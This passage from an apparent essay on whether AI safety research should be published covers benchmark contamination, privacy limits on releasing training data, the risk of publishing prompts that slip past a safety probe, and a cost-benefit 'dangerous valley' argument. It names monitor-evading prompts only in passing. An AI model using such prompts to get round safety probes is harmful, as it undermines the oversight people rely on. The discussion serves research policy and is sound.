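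Tests can lose their value once they are public. Lambert and colleagues found questions from popular benchmarks, including safety tests, in several open training datasets. A model trained on such data may score well because it has seen the questions. The team released cleaned versions of the datasets, but other developers may still be using the originals.

Commercial secrecy is harder to defend on safety grounds, though some of it protects users. OpenAI couldn't simply have published all of InstructGPT's training data, because the data came from customers' prompts and OpenAI had to remove personal information before training on it.

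These risks are greater for some parts of a method than for others. An attacker would learn fairly little from the design of a probe, but could immediately use a list of prompts that get past it. A developer could publish the design, the training code and the overall error rates, and show the list only to people who need it to check the work. This would leave out some capable researchers, particularly those without connections to a safety institute or a large company.

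Guest and colleagues also warn that spreading a safety method that only partly works can do harm. Suppose a company would earn $100 million by releasing a system that is expected to do $1 billion of harm, and would have to pay for a fifth of that harm. It would lose money, so it doesn't release the system. Now a new method reduces the expected harm to $400 million. The company's share falls to $80 million and the release becomes profitable, but if the company's earnings are the only benefit, society is $300 million worse off than with no release. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. A sufficiently effective method would prevent this outcome, and so would a regulator with the power to block the release.
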